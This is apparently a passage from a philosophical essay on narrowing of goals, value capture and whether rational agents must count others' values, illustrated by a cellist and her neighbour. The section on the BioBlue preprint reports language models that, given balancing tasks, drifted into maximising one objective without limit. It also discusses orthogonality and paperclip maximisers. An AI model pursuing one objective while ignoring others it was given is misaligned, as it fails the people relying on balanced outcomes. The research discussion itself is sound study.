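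Ordóñez and colleagues also blame specific, challenging goals for several corporate scandals. In the early 1990s, for example, the retailer Sears set its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they began to overcharge customers and do unnecessary repairs. Cases like this show that a quota can accompany fraud, but not how often, because nobody has counted the firms that set similar quotas and remained honest. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had spent decades developing the theory of goal setting, accused the critics of poor scholarship. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues defended themselves and set out where they disagreed in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*.

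Hundreds of experiments have found that people perform better with specific, challenging goals than when told to do their best, and Ordóñez and colleagues accept this. The two sides' evidence is mostly compatible, because a goal can improve the results it targets while worsening others, and an experiment that measures only the targeted results won't detect the harm. Staw and Boettger could detect it in their proofreading study because they counted both kinds of error.

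A target can also make people stop early. In 1997, Camerer and colleagues reported that New York taxi drivers tended to aim for a fixed daily income, so they went home sooner on days when fares came quickly. Henry Farber later analysed far more trips and found that drivers generally work longer when they can earn more. Whichever finding is right, a driver who stops at a set income is satisficing, so a definite target doesn't by itself turn someone into a maximiser.

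### One need overriding the rest

In 2021, Kruglanski and colleagues proposed a general theory of extremism. They define extremism as a motivational imbalance in which one need overrides a person's other needs. Most people want several things at once, and each rules out some ways of getting the rest. A man who wants to lose weight also wants to stay healthy and eat with his family, so he doesn't starve himself. If the wish to be thin becomes dominant, his other needs no longer hold him back, and he may consider starving himself.

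The theory is meant to cover extreme diets, dangerous sports and political violence, among other things. It explains why a person in this state starts to use means she would previously have ruled out, rather than just spending more time on an ordinary pursuit. Besides practising for more hours, Marta might play through an injury, or borrow money from Anna for a better cello without intending to repay it.

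This framework connects findings from many fields, and no single experiment could establish it. One difficulty is telling when a need has overridden the others without relying on the behaviour that the framework is supposed to explain. If our only evidence that the man's wish to be thin dominates is that he is starving himself, we can't use that dominance to explain why he starves himself. Researchers would have to measure the imbalance separately, perhaps by testing beforehand how strongly his dieting suppresses thoughts of food and family.

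The word "overriding" could also describe either a hunger striker whose cause outweighs her health and her children or one who has stopped caring about them. And even finding that a person's needs are badly out of balance wouldn't show that her cause is bad.

### Sacred values

Some people won't weigh a value against others at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred when a community treats it as having infinite or transcendent importance, so that even comparing it with something like money seems wrong. In an experiment he published with colleagues in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. They were outraged if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he decided at once.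 But when he had to choose between two sick children, they thought better of him for deliberating.

Taken literally, a sacred value has lexical priority over money, but people's commitments are usually less strict. In experiments published in 2000, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people who had called some value absolute to think of cases in which the benefits might be large enough to justify violating it. Many then withdrew the claim. People were also more willing to accept a violation when the harm was small or unlikely. This suggests that many sacred values have a very large but finite weight.

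Even when someone does refuse to trade a value, she may not try to maximise it. A participant who is furious with the administrator doesn't usually give all her money to a children's hospital. She honours the boy's life by refusing to put a price on it, not by trying to save as many lives as possible. Such refusals can even limit optimisation. If Marta would never betray Anna for her career, she won't do it for the cello, however much it would improve her playing.

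Tetlock's participants were also judging an imaginary hospital administrator. A person may express outrage partly to show others what sort of person she is, and might deliberate for a long time herself if she ran the hospital.

### Value capture

In "Value Capture" (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how a narrow measure can change what a person values, not only what she does for a while. People with rich, subtle or still unclear values enter a setting, often an institution, that offers a simple version of those values. Value capture happens when they adopt the simple version unmodified and it comes to dominate their reasoning. For example, someone takes up exercise for her health and ends up caring about the number of steps on her fitness tracker, or joins a social network to talk to people and ends up pursuing likes.

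Nguyen's explanation begins with what institutions need. A large organisation has to compare people in different places, so it prefers measures that anyone can apply and understand without knowing the details. Numbers are easy to pass around because they leave those details out. They also appeal to the people being measured. With a number, people can more easily see how they are doing, explain their success to others, and get some of the pleasure of a game, in which everybody knows what counts as winning, than they can with their own idea of a good life.

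One of his main examples comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the rankings of American law schools. Schools differ in what they are good at and whom they serve, and applicants once had to consider what they wanted from a legal education. The rankings put every school on one scale. Many applicants then aimed for the highest-ranked school that would admit them, without asking whether the ranking measured what they wanted.

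Suppose Marta's conservatoire gives its students an app that records their practice minutes and shows a weekly table. She joined to become a more expressive player, but she starts choosing exercises she can repeat for hours without tiring. She feels guilty after an evening listening to a great cellist, because listening doesn't count. When she forgot to mention her friends to her teacher, she could recognise the omission as soon as she thought of them. Value capture is harder for her to notice, because she now judges her playing by the minutes.

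Marta may only be responding to an incentive. If the table decides who gets a scholarship, even a student who doesn't care about minutes has a reason to collect them. That alone wouldn't be value capture, because Nguyen's account concerns the standards a person uses in her own thinking. Abolishing the table would be one way to find out. If Marta then buys her own timer, the table has probably changed what she cares about, but if she is relieved and goes back to playing expressively, it had only changed her incentives.

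Another objection is that we get all our values from other people. A child learns what friendship is from her family, and nobody thinks of this as capture. Nguyen replies that most inherited values leave room for adjustment. Marta can learn about friendship from her parents and then work out what her friendship with Anna requires. But she can't adjust what the app counts as a minute, because the table is useful only if it counts everyone's minutes the same way.

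Simple measures can also correct people's mistakes. A person who thinks she exercises a lot may learn from a step tracker that she hardly walks, and a conservatoire that records nothing may favour whichever students charm the teachers. Nguyen doesn't deny that measures are useful. His examples make it believable that a measure can replace the value it stood for, but they don't show how often this happens. To find out, one would have to follow people over time and ask about their values before and after they started using a measure. Someone who has come to value the step count itself may also still stop at 10,000 steps and go to dinner, so capture need not lead to optimising at the expense of everything else.

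### Language models with two objectives

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, a preprint that they revised in February 2026, looked for a similar narrowing in two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They placed each model in four simple simulations that consist of text and numbers. At every step, the model received the current state, its latest rewards and the whole history so far, and replied with one number or two. Each simulation lasted for 100 steps, and each model went through it ten times. The tasks were:

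- harvesting a crop that regrows faster when more of it is left;
- keeping one bodily level near a target despite random changes;
- keeping two independent levels near their targets;
- dividing up to ten units per step between two objectives with diminishing returns.

Both models usually kept a single level near its target, including by doing nothing when the level was already too high. With two objectives, they often began well and then drifted into increasing one of them without limit.

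The last task is much like Marta's problem of dividing ten hours. The totals for objectives A and B start at 110 and 120, and the reward for each grows with the logarithm of its total. There is a further penalty for letting the two totals drift apart. The sensible policy is to bring them level and keep them there, which would take both to 615. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku did this instead:

| Step | Units given to A and B | Total of A | Total of B |
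|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6, 4 | 134 | 146 |
| 8 | 9, 1 | 158 | 152 |
| 11 | 10, 0 | 186 | 154 |
| 100 | 10, 0 | 1,076 | 154 |

From step 11 on, B received nothing. By the reward formulas, ten more units of A earned about 0.9 at the last step, whereas ten units of B would have earned about 6.3. The penalty for imbalance had reached 460 per step. Even without that penalty, the run earned about 254 from harvesting, compared with about 337 for a run that ended with equal totals. The model was given every objective and did worse by the rewards it was supposed to optimise, so it wasn't exploiting a badly written reward, as the system that maximised revenue and engagement on the website did.

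Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that balancing the totals was beneficial improved the results but didn't prevent every failure. With this hint, one run of GPT-4o mini ended at 125 and 1,105, and one run of Claude 3.5 Haiku ended at 659 and 571, which is only slightly lopsided.

One run with two bodily levels is better evidence that a model can lose track of a limit than that it gives up one objective for another. GPT-4o mini finished with the second level 10,978 units above its target of 100, but the first only 3 units from its target. It had added as many as 325 units to the second level at a time, and one addition of that size brought a reward of 325 and a penalty of nearly 110,000. The levels were independent, so the model could raise one without sacrificing the other.

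The models did not always fail by maximising. In the harvesting task, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, but GPT-4o mini often let the crop reach its maximum and then harvested too little, repeating the same few numbers.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't claim to know the cause, but they suggest that a model may imitate its own recent actions, fall back on maximising when it is unsure, or drift into a different internal state during a long, repetitive task. They also suspect that its training favours adding up rewards as though returns were constant. Imitation fits the numbers in some runs particularly well. In the GPT-4o mini run that ended at 125 and 1,105, the first six answers were 5 and 5, 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, 0 and 10. A program trained to continue text could produce this by continuing the sequence and then repeating itself, without giving one objective more weight than the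 other.

These results have other limitations. The researchers labelled the failures by hand, and they chose runs to illustrate types of failure without reporting how often each type occurred. Some runs succeeded throughout. The instructions also told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", so the experiments can't show that a model would start optimising unprompted. They also don't show that either model valued A or B, since a model can follow an instruction without having any lasting attitude to what the instruction mentions. They test whether a model that has to balance two things goes on balancing them. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to the much more capable models of 2026.

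It remains unclear how common the problem is, even for these two. Pihlakas and Kuriakose call the failures systematic in the preprint, but Pihlakas (2025) writes in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* that models "occasionally" flip into pursuing one objective. The blueprint, a plan for further research, proposes an automatic detector to record how often models flip and at which step. It also proposes trials with other models, different instructions and regular reminders of the task.

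One proposed test could help distinguish the explanations. Researchers could hide the history and show the model only the latest totals, since the current state contains everything it needs to choose well. If the runaway behaviour then disappeared, imitation of earlier answers would be the likely cause. If it continued, imitation couldn't be the whole explanation, though Pihlakas points out that a model might infer what it had been doing from two very unequal totals, and carry on.

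## Whether consistency requires an agent to count others' values

An agent can also knowingly neglect what others value. Suppose Marta moves into the flat above Tom, a nurse who works nights and sleeps until two in the afternoon. She practises the cello from nine because her hands are at their best in the morning, and she knows that it keeps him awake. His sleep has a weight of 0 in her utility function, and no table of practice minutes has changed what she cares about. Her preferences satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory. Has she made a mistake?

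### Three senses of "justified"

Someone who calls Marta's practising justified could mean any of these:

- It fits her own preferences.
- There is good reason for it, whatever she prefers.
- She can defend it to the people it affects, by giving Tom grounds that he could reasonably accept.

A choice can pass one of these tests and fail another. Some utilitarians would say that the town in Nozick's example has good reason to punish an innocent man to calm the mob, but it is hard to imagine how anyone could justify this to the man himself. If everyone in the building is happy for Marta to play scales at nine, she can justify playing them to all of her neighbours, even if she hates scales and playing them does her no good.

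A utility function records the agent's preferences, so it shows only whether a choice fits them. Concluding that Marta has a reason to practise requires a further claim about reasons, for example that they all come from preferences. Many philosophers accept that claim, but it isn't part of the theorem, and if it is true, no choice is ever justified in the second sense. Likewise, if Tom knocks on Marta's door and she tells him that practising maximises her expected utility, he learns only that she wants to practise, which he already knew.

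Marta therefore can't cite her utility function to show that she is right to ignore Tom. This doesn't show that she is wrong to, and a long tradition in philosophy holds that no reasoning could.

### Hume, Williams and Street on indifference

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume claimed that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He thought reason can tell us what is true and what causes what, so it can correct a desire that rests on a mistake, such as wanting a piece of fruit because you wrongly think it will be delicious. But if Marta has every fact right and still doesn't care whether Tom sleeps, she has no mistake to correct. Hume thought people usually do care about others. In a later book he asked whether anyone out walking would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement. On his view,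 fellow feeling stops us, and a person without it isn't reasoning badly.

Bernard Williams gave this view a more careful form in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the motives she already has. On this view, a person can want to do something and still have no reason to do it. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol. Deliberation can also uncover reasons. If Marta pictured Tom giving injections after three hours' sleep, she might find that she does care. But if sound deliberation from her present motives couldn't motivate her to wait until two, then on Williams's view she has no reason to wait. Her neighbours could fairly call her selfish, but they couldn't accuse her of overlooking a reason.

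Williams's main argument was that a reason must be something a person could act on. If a consideration couldn't move Marta to act however well she deliberated, he didn't see what calling it her reason could mean. His opponents reply that it would move her if she deliberated correctly, and that anyone who deliberates correctly sees that a sleepless nurse matters. Williams could accept this only if the definition of "correctly" didn't already assume that the nurse matters.

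Sharon Street, who thinks that an agent's reasons depend on the values she starts with, discusses ideally coherent eccentrics, agents whose values are bizarre but contain no errors of fact or logic. One is an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to torture people. Street accepts that he has reason to torture, but adds that he would be very unlike any human being, including the real Caligula, and that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him. So on her view, his choice is justified only in the first sense, because his reason to torture comes entirely from his own values and he could not justify the choice to his victims.

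### Which agents are possible

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a highly intelligent agent could have such values. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

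Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He leaves open whether a brilliant paperclip maximiser would be fully rational in some richer sense. His orthogonality thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, but he doesn't rely on that view. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them, or it might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. He similarly argues that even if moral facts exist and anyone who fully understands them must act on them, a machine could still plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to understand them.

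Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, supports the claim by imagining aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, so it could answer them too. The weak form of the thesis is that some such agent is possible. The strong form is that the agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or defective in any way, because making paperclips is no harder for an agent that wants them than for one that is paid to make them.

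An agent can be possible without being likely. The word "orthogonal" makes it easy to confuse possibility with likelihood and assume that we can infer nothing about an agent's probable goals from its intelligence. That stronger claim would need evidence about how agents come to exist, since evolution, imitation of humans and deliberate design may each favour some goals over others. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends what he describes as a narrower version of the thesis than Bostrom's, and he too begins by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist.

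The thesis also doesn't show that indifference to others is justified. Yudkowsky calls it a descriptive claim that implies nothing in favour of paperclips or against sapient life. A paperclip maximiser chooses actions by how many paperclips they would produce, without considering whether paperclips are worth having, so its behaviour can't tell us whether they are. The thesis does conflict with the view that knowing what is morally right must motivate any agent. But someone can accept the thesis in full and still hold that a paperclip maximiser has overwhelming reason to stop, which it will never recognise.

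### Sidgwick's point of view of the universe

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a rational person must care about everyone's good. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is rational for me to aim at my own good.
2. From "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", my good matters no more than anyone else's.
3. A rational being must aim at good in general, and not only at one part of it.
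4. I must therefore give as much weight to other people's good as to an equal amount of my own.

Sidgwick supplied the best objection. If an egoist says that his happiness is good from the universe's point of view, he cannot answer the argument, because from that point of view his happiness matters no more than anyone else's. But he may say only that he ought to seek his own happiness, and decline to take up any wider point of view. Sidgwick thought that such a person does not contradict himself. He also thought that the distinction between one individual and another is real and fundamental, so it is reasonable for me to be especially concerned with how my own life goes. As Nye, Plunkett and Ku (2015) put it in *Non-Consequentialism Demystified*, practical reason then threatens to contradict itself, since it supports self-interest as strongly as the general good. Sidgwick found this so troubling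 that he ended the book's first edition by saying that the attempt to frame a perfect ideal of rational conduct was doomed to fail.

Sidgwick raised a difficulty for the egoist by asking why a person should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later if he needn't give one up for somebody else. If the egoist can disregard another person's pleasure because it isn't his, perhaps he can also disregard his own future pleasure because it isn't happening now. He can reply that he will still be himself in old age but will never be the other person. That reply is consistent, but he then has to explain why identity matters so much and time so little.

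Marta isn't quite an egoist, though, which weakens her position. She may think that her practising matters because music matters, whoever plays it. If so, she has taken a point of view wider than her own, and she has to explain why cello music matters from there but a nurse's work doesn't, or the recordings Tom might enjoy if he were less tired. To avoid the question, she would have to stop claiming that music is good and say only that she wants it. Most musicians would find that a loss. The paperclip maximiser wouldn't face this loss, because it doesn't claim that paperclips are good.

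Nye and colleagues offer a different account of how goodness gives people reasons. A good state of affairs is one that it is fitting to desire, and there is reason to do whatever it is fitting to be motivated to do. Some fitting motives aim at an outcome, such as Tom's getting some rest. But others, they argue, aim at doing or not doing something, such as keeping a promise to him, even where breaking it would do slightly more good. If they are right, what is good from Sidgwick's point of view of the universe would give Marta reason to count Tom without turning her into someone who only adds up benefits. On this account, an agent who didn't care about Tom would be flawed but not inconsistent, because they would lack a fitting desire, much as a person who felt no fear of a charging bull would lack a fitting fear.

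### Nagel on being one person among others

Thomas Nagel tried to show that the egoist's position is unstable. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he began with prudence. If I know that I will have reason to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks, I have reason to start learning it now, even if I feel no present desire to. I can see this because I think of the present as one time among others in my life. Nagel thought that a similar argument applies to other people. Applied to Marta, it goes like this:

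1. Marta can think of herself impersonally, as one person among many who are equally real.
2. When she judges that she has a reason to want her own pain to stop, she accepts a justification for wanting it to stop.
3. She must be able to make the same judgement, with the same practical force, when she thinks of that person impersonally. If she can't, she doesn't fully believe that she is just one person among others.
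4. Seen impersonally, the person in pain has no special claim because she happens to be Marta.
5. So there is reason for anyone to want that pain to stop, and equally reason for Marta to want Tom's to stop.

The weak point is the third step. An egoist can look at the world impersonally and judge that each person has reason to relieve his or her own pain. That judgement gives no one special treatment, but it doesn't move the egoist to do anything about Tom's pain, and he can deny that an impersonal judgement has to move him. It would be odd to call him a solipsist, since he knows that Tom exists and is in pain.

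Nagel later gave up the claim that every reason must be a reason for everyone. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he relied less on consistency and more on what pain is like. He imagined lying in a burn ward, wanting morphine, while the patient in the next bed says he hopes they both get some. An egoist would have to find this puzzling, because he can see why the other man wants morphine for himself but not why he wants it for anyone else, except perhaps to stop the groaning. Nagel thought nobody sees suffering this way, because the dreadfulness of pain doesn't seem to depend on whose it is.

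The example shows what it would be like to deny that pain matters whoever feels it, which is much stranger than admitting to being selfish. But the denial isn't contradictory, and an agent that has never felt pain might not find it strange. Nagel's argument also covers only some of what people value. He thought that everyone has a reason to want my headache to stop, but that if I badly want to climb Kilimanjaro, others may have no reason to want me to succeed. So Marta would have to count Tom's exhaustion, but perhaps not his ambition to visit every football ground in England.

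### Gewirth on what an agent needs

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth tried to begin with something that no agent could deny, which is that it acts for purposes. In Marta's case:

1. Marta acts for a purpose, so she regards the purpose as good, at least in the sense that she wants to achieve it.
2. She can't pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so she must regard these as necessary goods.
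3. She must therefore hold that she has a right to them, meaning that other people ought not to take them away.
4. She claims the right because she is an agent with purposes.
5. Tom is also an agent with purposes, so she must grant him the same right or contradict herself.

If she claims a right at all, it is hard for her to claim it only for herself. Gewirth pointed out that if she based it on some narrower ground, such as being a gifted cellist, she would have to accept losing it if she injured her wrist and could no longer play, even though she would need her freedom just as much.

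Critics have mostly attacked the earlier move from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player needs her queen and does all she can to protect it, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave it alone. Marta could likewise want her freedom more than anything, and fight for it, without thinking that anyone else is obliged to respect it. Gewirth answered that if she denies that others ought to leave her alone, she accepts that they *may* interfere, and she can't accept this while insisting that she must have her freedom.

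That reply seems to depend on two meanings of "may". Marta might hold that no rule forbids others to interfere, which isn't the same as giving them her permission, and she can still oppose them. So an agent who never speaks of rights can escape the argument, though she gives up any complaint when someone wrongs her. If a more powerful neighbour locked Marta in the cellar, she could plead, bargain or break down the door, but she couldn't protest that he had no right to do it. Few people could live like that, but it would hardly matter to an agent strong enough never to need to protest.

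Gewirth's conclusion is also narrower than Sidgwick's. Marta would have to respect Tom's freedom and well-being, which probably includes his sleep. She wouldn't have to maximise them, or care about everything else he values.

### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

Christine Korsgaard begins from the fact that people can step back from their desires. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that a person who wants to do something can always ask whether to act on the desire, and so needs a reason. Her argument then has these steps:

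1. Marta finds reasons in her practical identities, the descriptions under which she values herself, such as cellist and friend.
2. She could give up any of these, but she needs some of them, because she is a reflective being who can't act without reasons. Korsgaard calls this her humanity.
3. In taking her reasons from these identities, she therefore treats her humanity as valuable.
4. Reasons are public. They can't have force for one person only.
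5. She must therefore value Tom's humanity as well.

Marta may not have to value whatever makes her valuing possible. She couldn't value anything without oxygen either, but she doesn't value oxygen for its own sake. Korsgaard can reply that oxygen only keeps Marta alive, whereas her need for reasons gives her identities, such as being a cellist, their authority over her. But Marta might answer that she gets up in the morning because she loves the cello, and that she has no further view about the value of needing reasons. Street makes a more general objection. Whenever we ask whether something is valuable, we have to rely on other values we already hold, and nothing guarantees that these will include humanity.

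G. A. Cohen objected to Korsgaard's argument with the example of an idealised Mafioso, who lives by a code of strength and honour and feels bound by it in the way she describes. Korsgaard accepted that the code gives him a real obligation, but said that deeper reflection would lead him to a stronger one, to give up his way of life. Whether reflection would lead him there depends on the disputed steps in her argument.

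To show that reasons are public, Korsgaard describes a teacher and a student trying to arrange a meeting. The teacher suggests the hour after class, the student says she has another class then, and the teacher has to suggest something else. Each treats the other's reasons as ones they both have to deal with. This describes most conversations fairly well, but the teacher and student both want the meeting. A burglar who learns that the owner will be home by six also takes account of someone else's plans, but only to avoid being caught.

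Still, Marta would find it hard to treat all reasons as private. When she asks Anna to come to a concert and says it would mean a lot to her, she expects Anna to take that as a reason to come. If Marta never treats Anna's reasons as reasons for herself, she is working out how to get Anna to the concert more than she is asking her.

### Parfit on agony and Tuesdays

Derek Parfit thought that it was a mistake to look for reasons in an agent's desires or commitments at all. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that facts give us reasons to want things. One of his main arguments concerns agony:

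1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony.
2. If all reasons depended on what a person wants now, or would want after thinking clearly about the facts, someone who had no such desire would have no such reason.
3. So some reasons don't depend on desire.

Hume's followers can deny the first premise. They may say that nearly everyone has this reason because nearly everyone wants to avoid agony, but that an agent who didn't want to avoid it would not have the reason. Parfit had already described such an agent in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose a terrible operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one who suffers, but he doesn't care until Tuesday comes.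 Parfit thought him plainly irrational.

Street defends the man by asking for more detail, and argues that he is not so obviously irrational in either of two versions of the case. In the first, he begins to care about the pain at midnight, when Tuesday starts. He arranges on Monday for the operation to go ahead and tries on Tuesday to stop it, almost as if a new person had taken over his body for the day. In the second, he stays indifferent all through Tuesday. But then perhaps he feels the pain with detachment, like a monk walking on hot coals, and doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way.

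In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell objects that the detached man isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. He may only prefer to have his pains on days when they won't make him suffer, as anyone would. Suppose we offer him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will produce either experience, and on Tuesday it will convince him that the day is Wednesday, so his detachment can't help him. He cares about Tuesday's suffering if he chooses Wednesday, and he no longer looks reasonable if he chooses Tuesday.

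This seems to restore the force of Parfit's example. The example doesn't prove the man irrational, because someone who thinks all reasons depend on desire can call his choice horrifying and still say he has no reason to choose differently. But that is an uncomfortable thing to say about a man who is about to suffer for nothing. Bostrom takes no side, and says only that the man could be highly intelligent, since he might be excellent at planning.

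Parfit thought that agony is bad because of what it is like, and that this gives everyone a reason to care about it, whoever is in pain. An egoist can accept the argument about Tuesdays but reject this claim, because his pain on a Tuesday will still be his own. Even Parfit didn't think the claim requires complete impartiality. He held that when one act would be impartially best and another would be better for oneself or for people one is close to, one often has sufficient reason to do either.

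Philosophers disagree about what we would lose by denying Parfit's conclusion. According to the abstract of *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), in which philosophers Parfit had criticised respond to him, he argued that nothing matters if there are no objective truths about what we have reason to do. Street's contribution is called "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters", and a Humean can say that Tom matters a great deal to the people who love him. But Marta isn't one of them, so that wouldn't give her a reason to care about him.

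Parfit's argument also differs from Gewirth's and Korsgaard's because he doesn't claim that the indifferent agent contradicts herself. The man who ignores his future Tuesdays might satisfy every axiom of decision theory, and Parfit would still say that he is wrong to ignore them. If reasons of this sort exist, Marta can be mistaken about Tom without being inconsistent.

### Hare's fanatic

R. M. Hare tried to derive as much as he could from consistency alone. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argued that anyone who says "I ought to do this" commits herself to a universal prescription that anyone should do the same in any relevantly similar situation, including one in which she is on the receiving end. Suppose Marta says not only that she wants to practise at nine but that she ought to. She must then accept that if she worked nights and slept below a cellist, the cellist ought to practise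 even though it would keep her awake. If she can't accept this, she has to withdraw her claim.

Hare's example was a man who is thinking of having his debtor sent to prison, and who owes money to somebody else. If he says creditors ought to imprison people who don't pay, he is prescribing prison for himself. Even a man with no debts must consider what he would prescribe for the case in which he had some. The test works well against people who make exceptions in their own favour, and much ordinary wrongdoing is of this kind.

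The argument from consistency doesn't work against what Hare called a fanatic, someone who would uphold an ideal even if it meant sacrificing his own life and interests. (This sense of the word is unrelated to fanaticism about very small chances of very large gains.) Hare imagined telling a Nazi that new evidence shows that he and his wife have Jewish parents. Most Nazis, he thought, would realise that they didn't really believe in their principles. But one of them might say that he and his family must then die too.

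This man's prescription is universal. He would contradict himself only if he prescribed the killing in one position and rejected it in another, but he prescribes it in both. He may know all the facts about his victims and have imagined their suffering in detail, and still prescribe it. The test is whether a person can accept a principle whichever position he occupies. It excludes favouritism towards oneself, but it doesn't limit what someone may be willing to accept. A person who believed that all matter ought to become paperclips, and accepted that this included his own body, would also pass.

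Marta ignores Tom because she wants to play, while the fanatic sacrifices people for something he considers more important than anyone, himself included. Hare contrasted the fanatic with the liberal, who gives other people's ideals as much weight as his own. Hare thought that true fanatics were rare, and that most people who supported the Nazis did so because they believed false things or avoided thinking about the victims. If he was right, the test would persuade many people, but he admitted in 1963 that he could not show that a sincere, well-informed fanatic had made a logical error.

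### Hare's later argument

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried again with a new claim about what it takes to understand another person. Suppose Tom wants silence. Hare argued that Marta doesn't fully know what it is like to be Tom unless she now wants, as strongly as he does, for there to be silence if she were in exactly his position, with his desires instead of her own.

To see how this is meant to work, give Marta's wish to practise a strength of 4 and Tom's wish to sleep a strength of 7. Once she fully understands his position, she has a wish of strength 4 that the person upstairs should play and another of strength 7 that the person downstairs should have silence. Both wishes are now hers. A universal prescription has to apply whichever position she occupies, so she can't favour the first because she happens to live upstairs. All she can do is follow the stronger wish, as she would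 if two of her own desires conflicted, and wait until two. If three other neighbours each wanted to hear her play with a strength of 2, the total in favour would be 10, and she should play. Universal prescription, together with full understanding, has turned into a form of utilitarianism that adds up everyone's preferences. (The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion by a different route, from axioms about choice under uncertainty.)

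It is now harder to remain a fanatic. Suppose the fanatic's ideal has a strength of 50, and each victim's desire to live has a strength of 100. If he fully understands even one victim's situation, he acquires a wish that outweighs his ideal. Hare distinguished fanatics who can't or won't think this through from those who do. He could accuse the first kind of failing to understand what they were prescribing. The second kind could keep their ideal only if it was stronger than all the opposing preferences combined. In that case, Hare accepted that they should act on it, but he thought no actual person has an ideal that strong.

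Three thousand people who each hold the same mild ideal with a strength of 1 would still outweigh the lives of twenty victims at 100 each. Hare thought that moral principles should suit the world as it is, and that cases like this are too fanciful to count against his theory. But history offers many examples of a large majority with strong feelings about a small minority, and it would be better if the argument against persecution didn't depend on how many people are on each side.

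The fanatic can also deny the new claim about understanding. Before Ulysses sails past the Sirens, he knows that he will desperately want his crew to untie him. He understands this desire well enough to have himself tied to the mast, but he doesn't want them to obey it. Hare could reply that Ulysses is protecting his other future desires, since he would drown if they untied him. That reply doesn't apply to a pacifist who learns that an operation may turn him into an enthusiast for war. He can picture clearly what he would then want, and still hope that nobody gives him a gun. The fanatic thinks of the victim's position in the same way. He grants that if he were the victim, with the victim's desires, he would want to live, but he still wants his ideal to prevail even in that case.

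Williams added that a torturer needs a vivid sense of what his victim feels, because he uses it to decide what to do next. So understanding someone's pain doesn't guarantee wanting to stop it. Hare also had an answer to this. He held that to think of a person in some imagined situation as *me* is already to take that person's desires as my own. Most people do think about themselves this way most of the time, but it isn't clear that someone who imagines being the victim without taking the victim's side has failed to imagine it.

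Hare could argue from the fanatic's moral judgements, but an amoralist makes none. She never says that anyone ought to do anything, so she never prescribes anything universally, and Hare accepted in *Moral Thinking* that she doesn't contradict herself. He could only appeal to her own interests, on the grounds that people brought up to care about others usually have better lives.

Marta can go on ignoring Tom without risk of contradiction by denying that anyone is bound by rules about how to treat others, but a human being has to give up a lot to hold this position. Suppose Tom buys a trumpet and plays it at six every morning when he gets home. She can dislike it, stamp on the floor or offer him money to stop. But she can't tell him that he ought to be more considerate, and if she resents what he is doing, she is treating him as bound by a rule that she says binds nobody. She would also have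 to stop thinking that Anna ought to keep her secrets. The paperclip maximiser could take the same position without giving anything up, because it only needs to predict what Tom will do.

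## Cooperation, fair aggregation and uncertainty as reasons to count others' values

Marta has a reason to be considerate of Tom even if she makes no claims about what anyone ought to do. He can ruin her sleep with his trumpet as easily as she can ruin his, so both would gain from a truce. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to base morality on this kind of mutual benefit. Marta might also have reason to count Tom's values if she wants a ranking that is fair to everyone in the building, or if she thinks he might matter.

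### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Suppose that Marta and Tom are both moving out tomorrow and will never meet again. On their last morning, each can play or stay quiet while the other sleeps. These numbers, with Marta's first, include everything each of them cares about:

| | Tom stays quiet | Tom plays |
|---|---|---|
| Marta stays quiet | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Marta plays | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Tom does, Marta gets 1 more by playing, and the same is true of him. If each maximises, they both play and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if neither had played. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

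If they were staying for years, the threat of retaliation might be enough to keep them quiet. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier looked for a reason to cooperate that would work without such threats. A straightforward maximiser, in his terms, always does whatever gives her the most utility. A constrained maximiser keeps to a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if she expects the other person to do the same, even when she could gain by breaking it. She can do this without caring about Tom's sleep for its own sake. With anyone else, she acts like a straightforward maximiser.

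Her restraint can benefit her because other people can partly tell what she is like, and they cooperate only with those they trust. To work out how well they must be able to tell, let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools and exploits a constrained maximiser. In all other meetings, both sides get 1.

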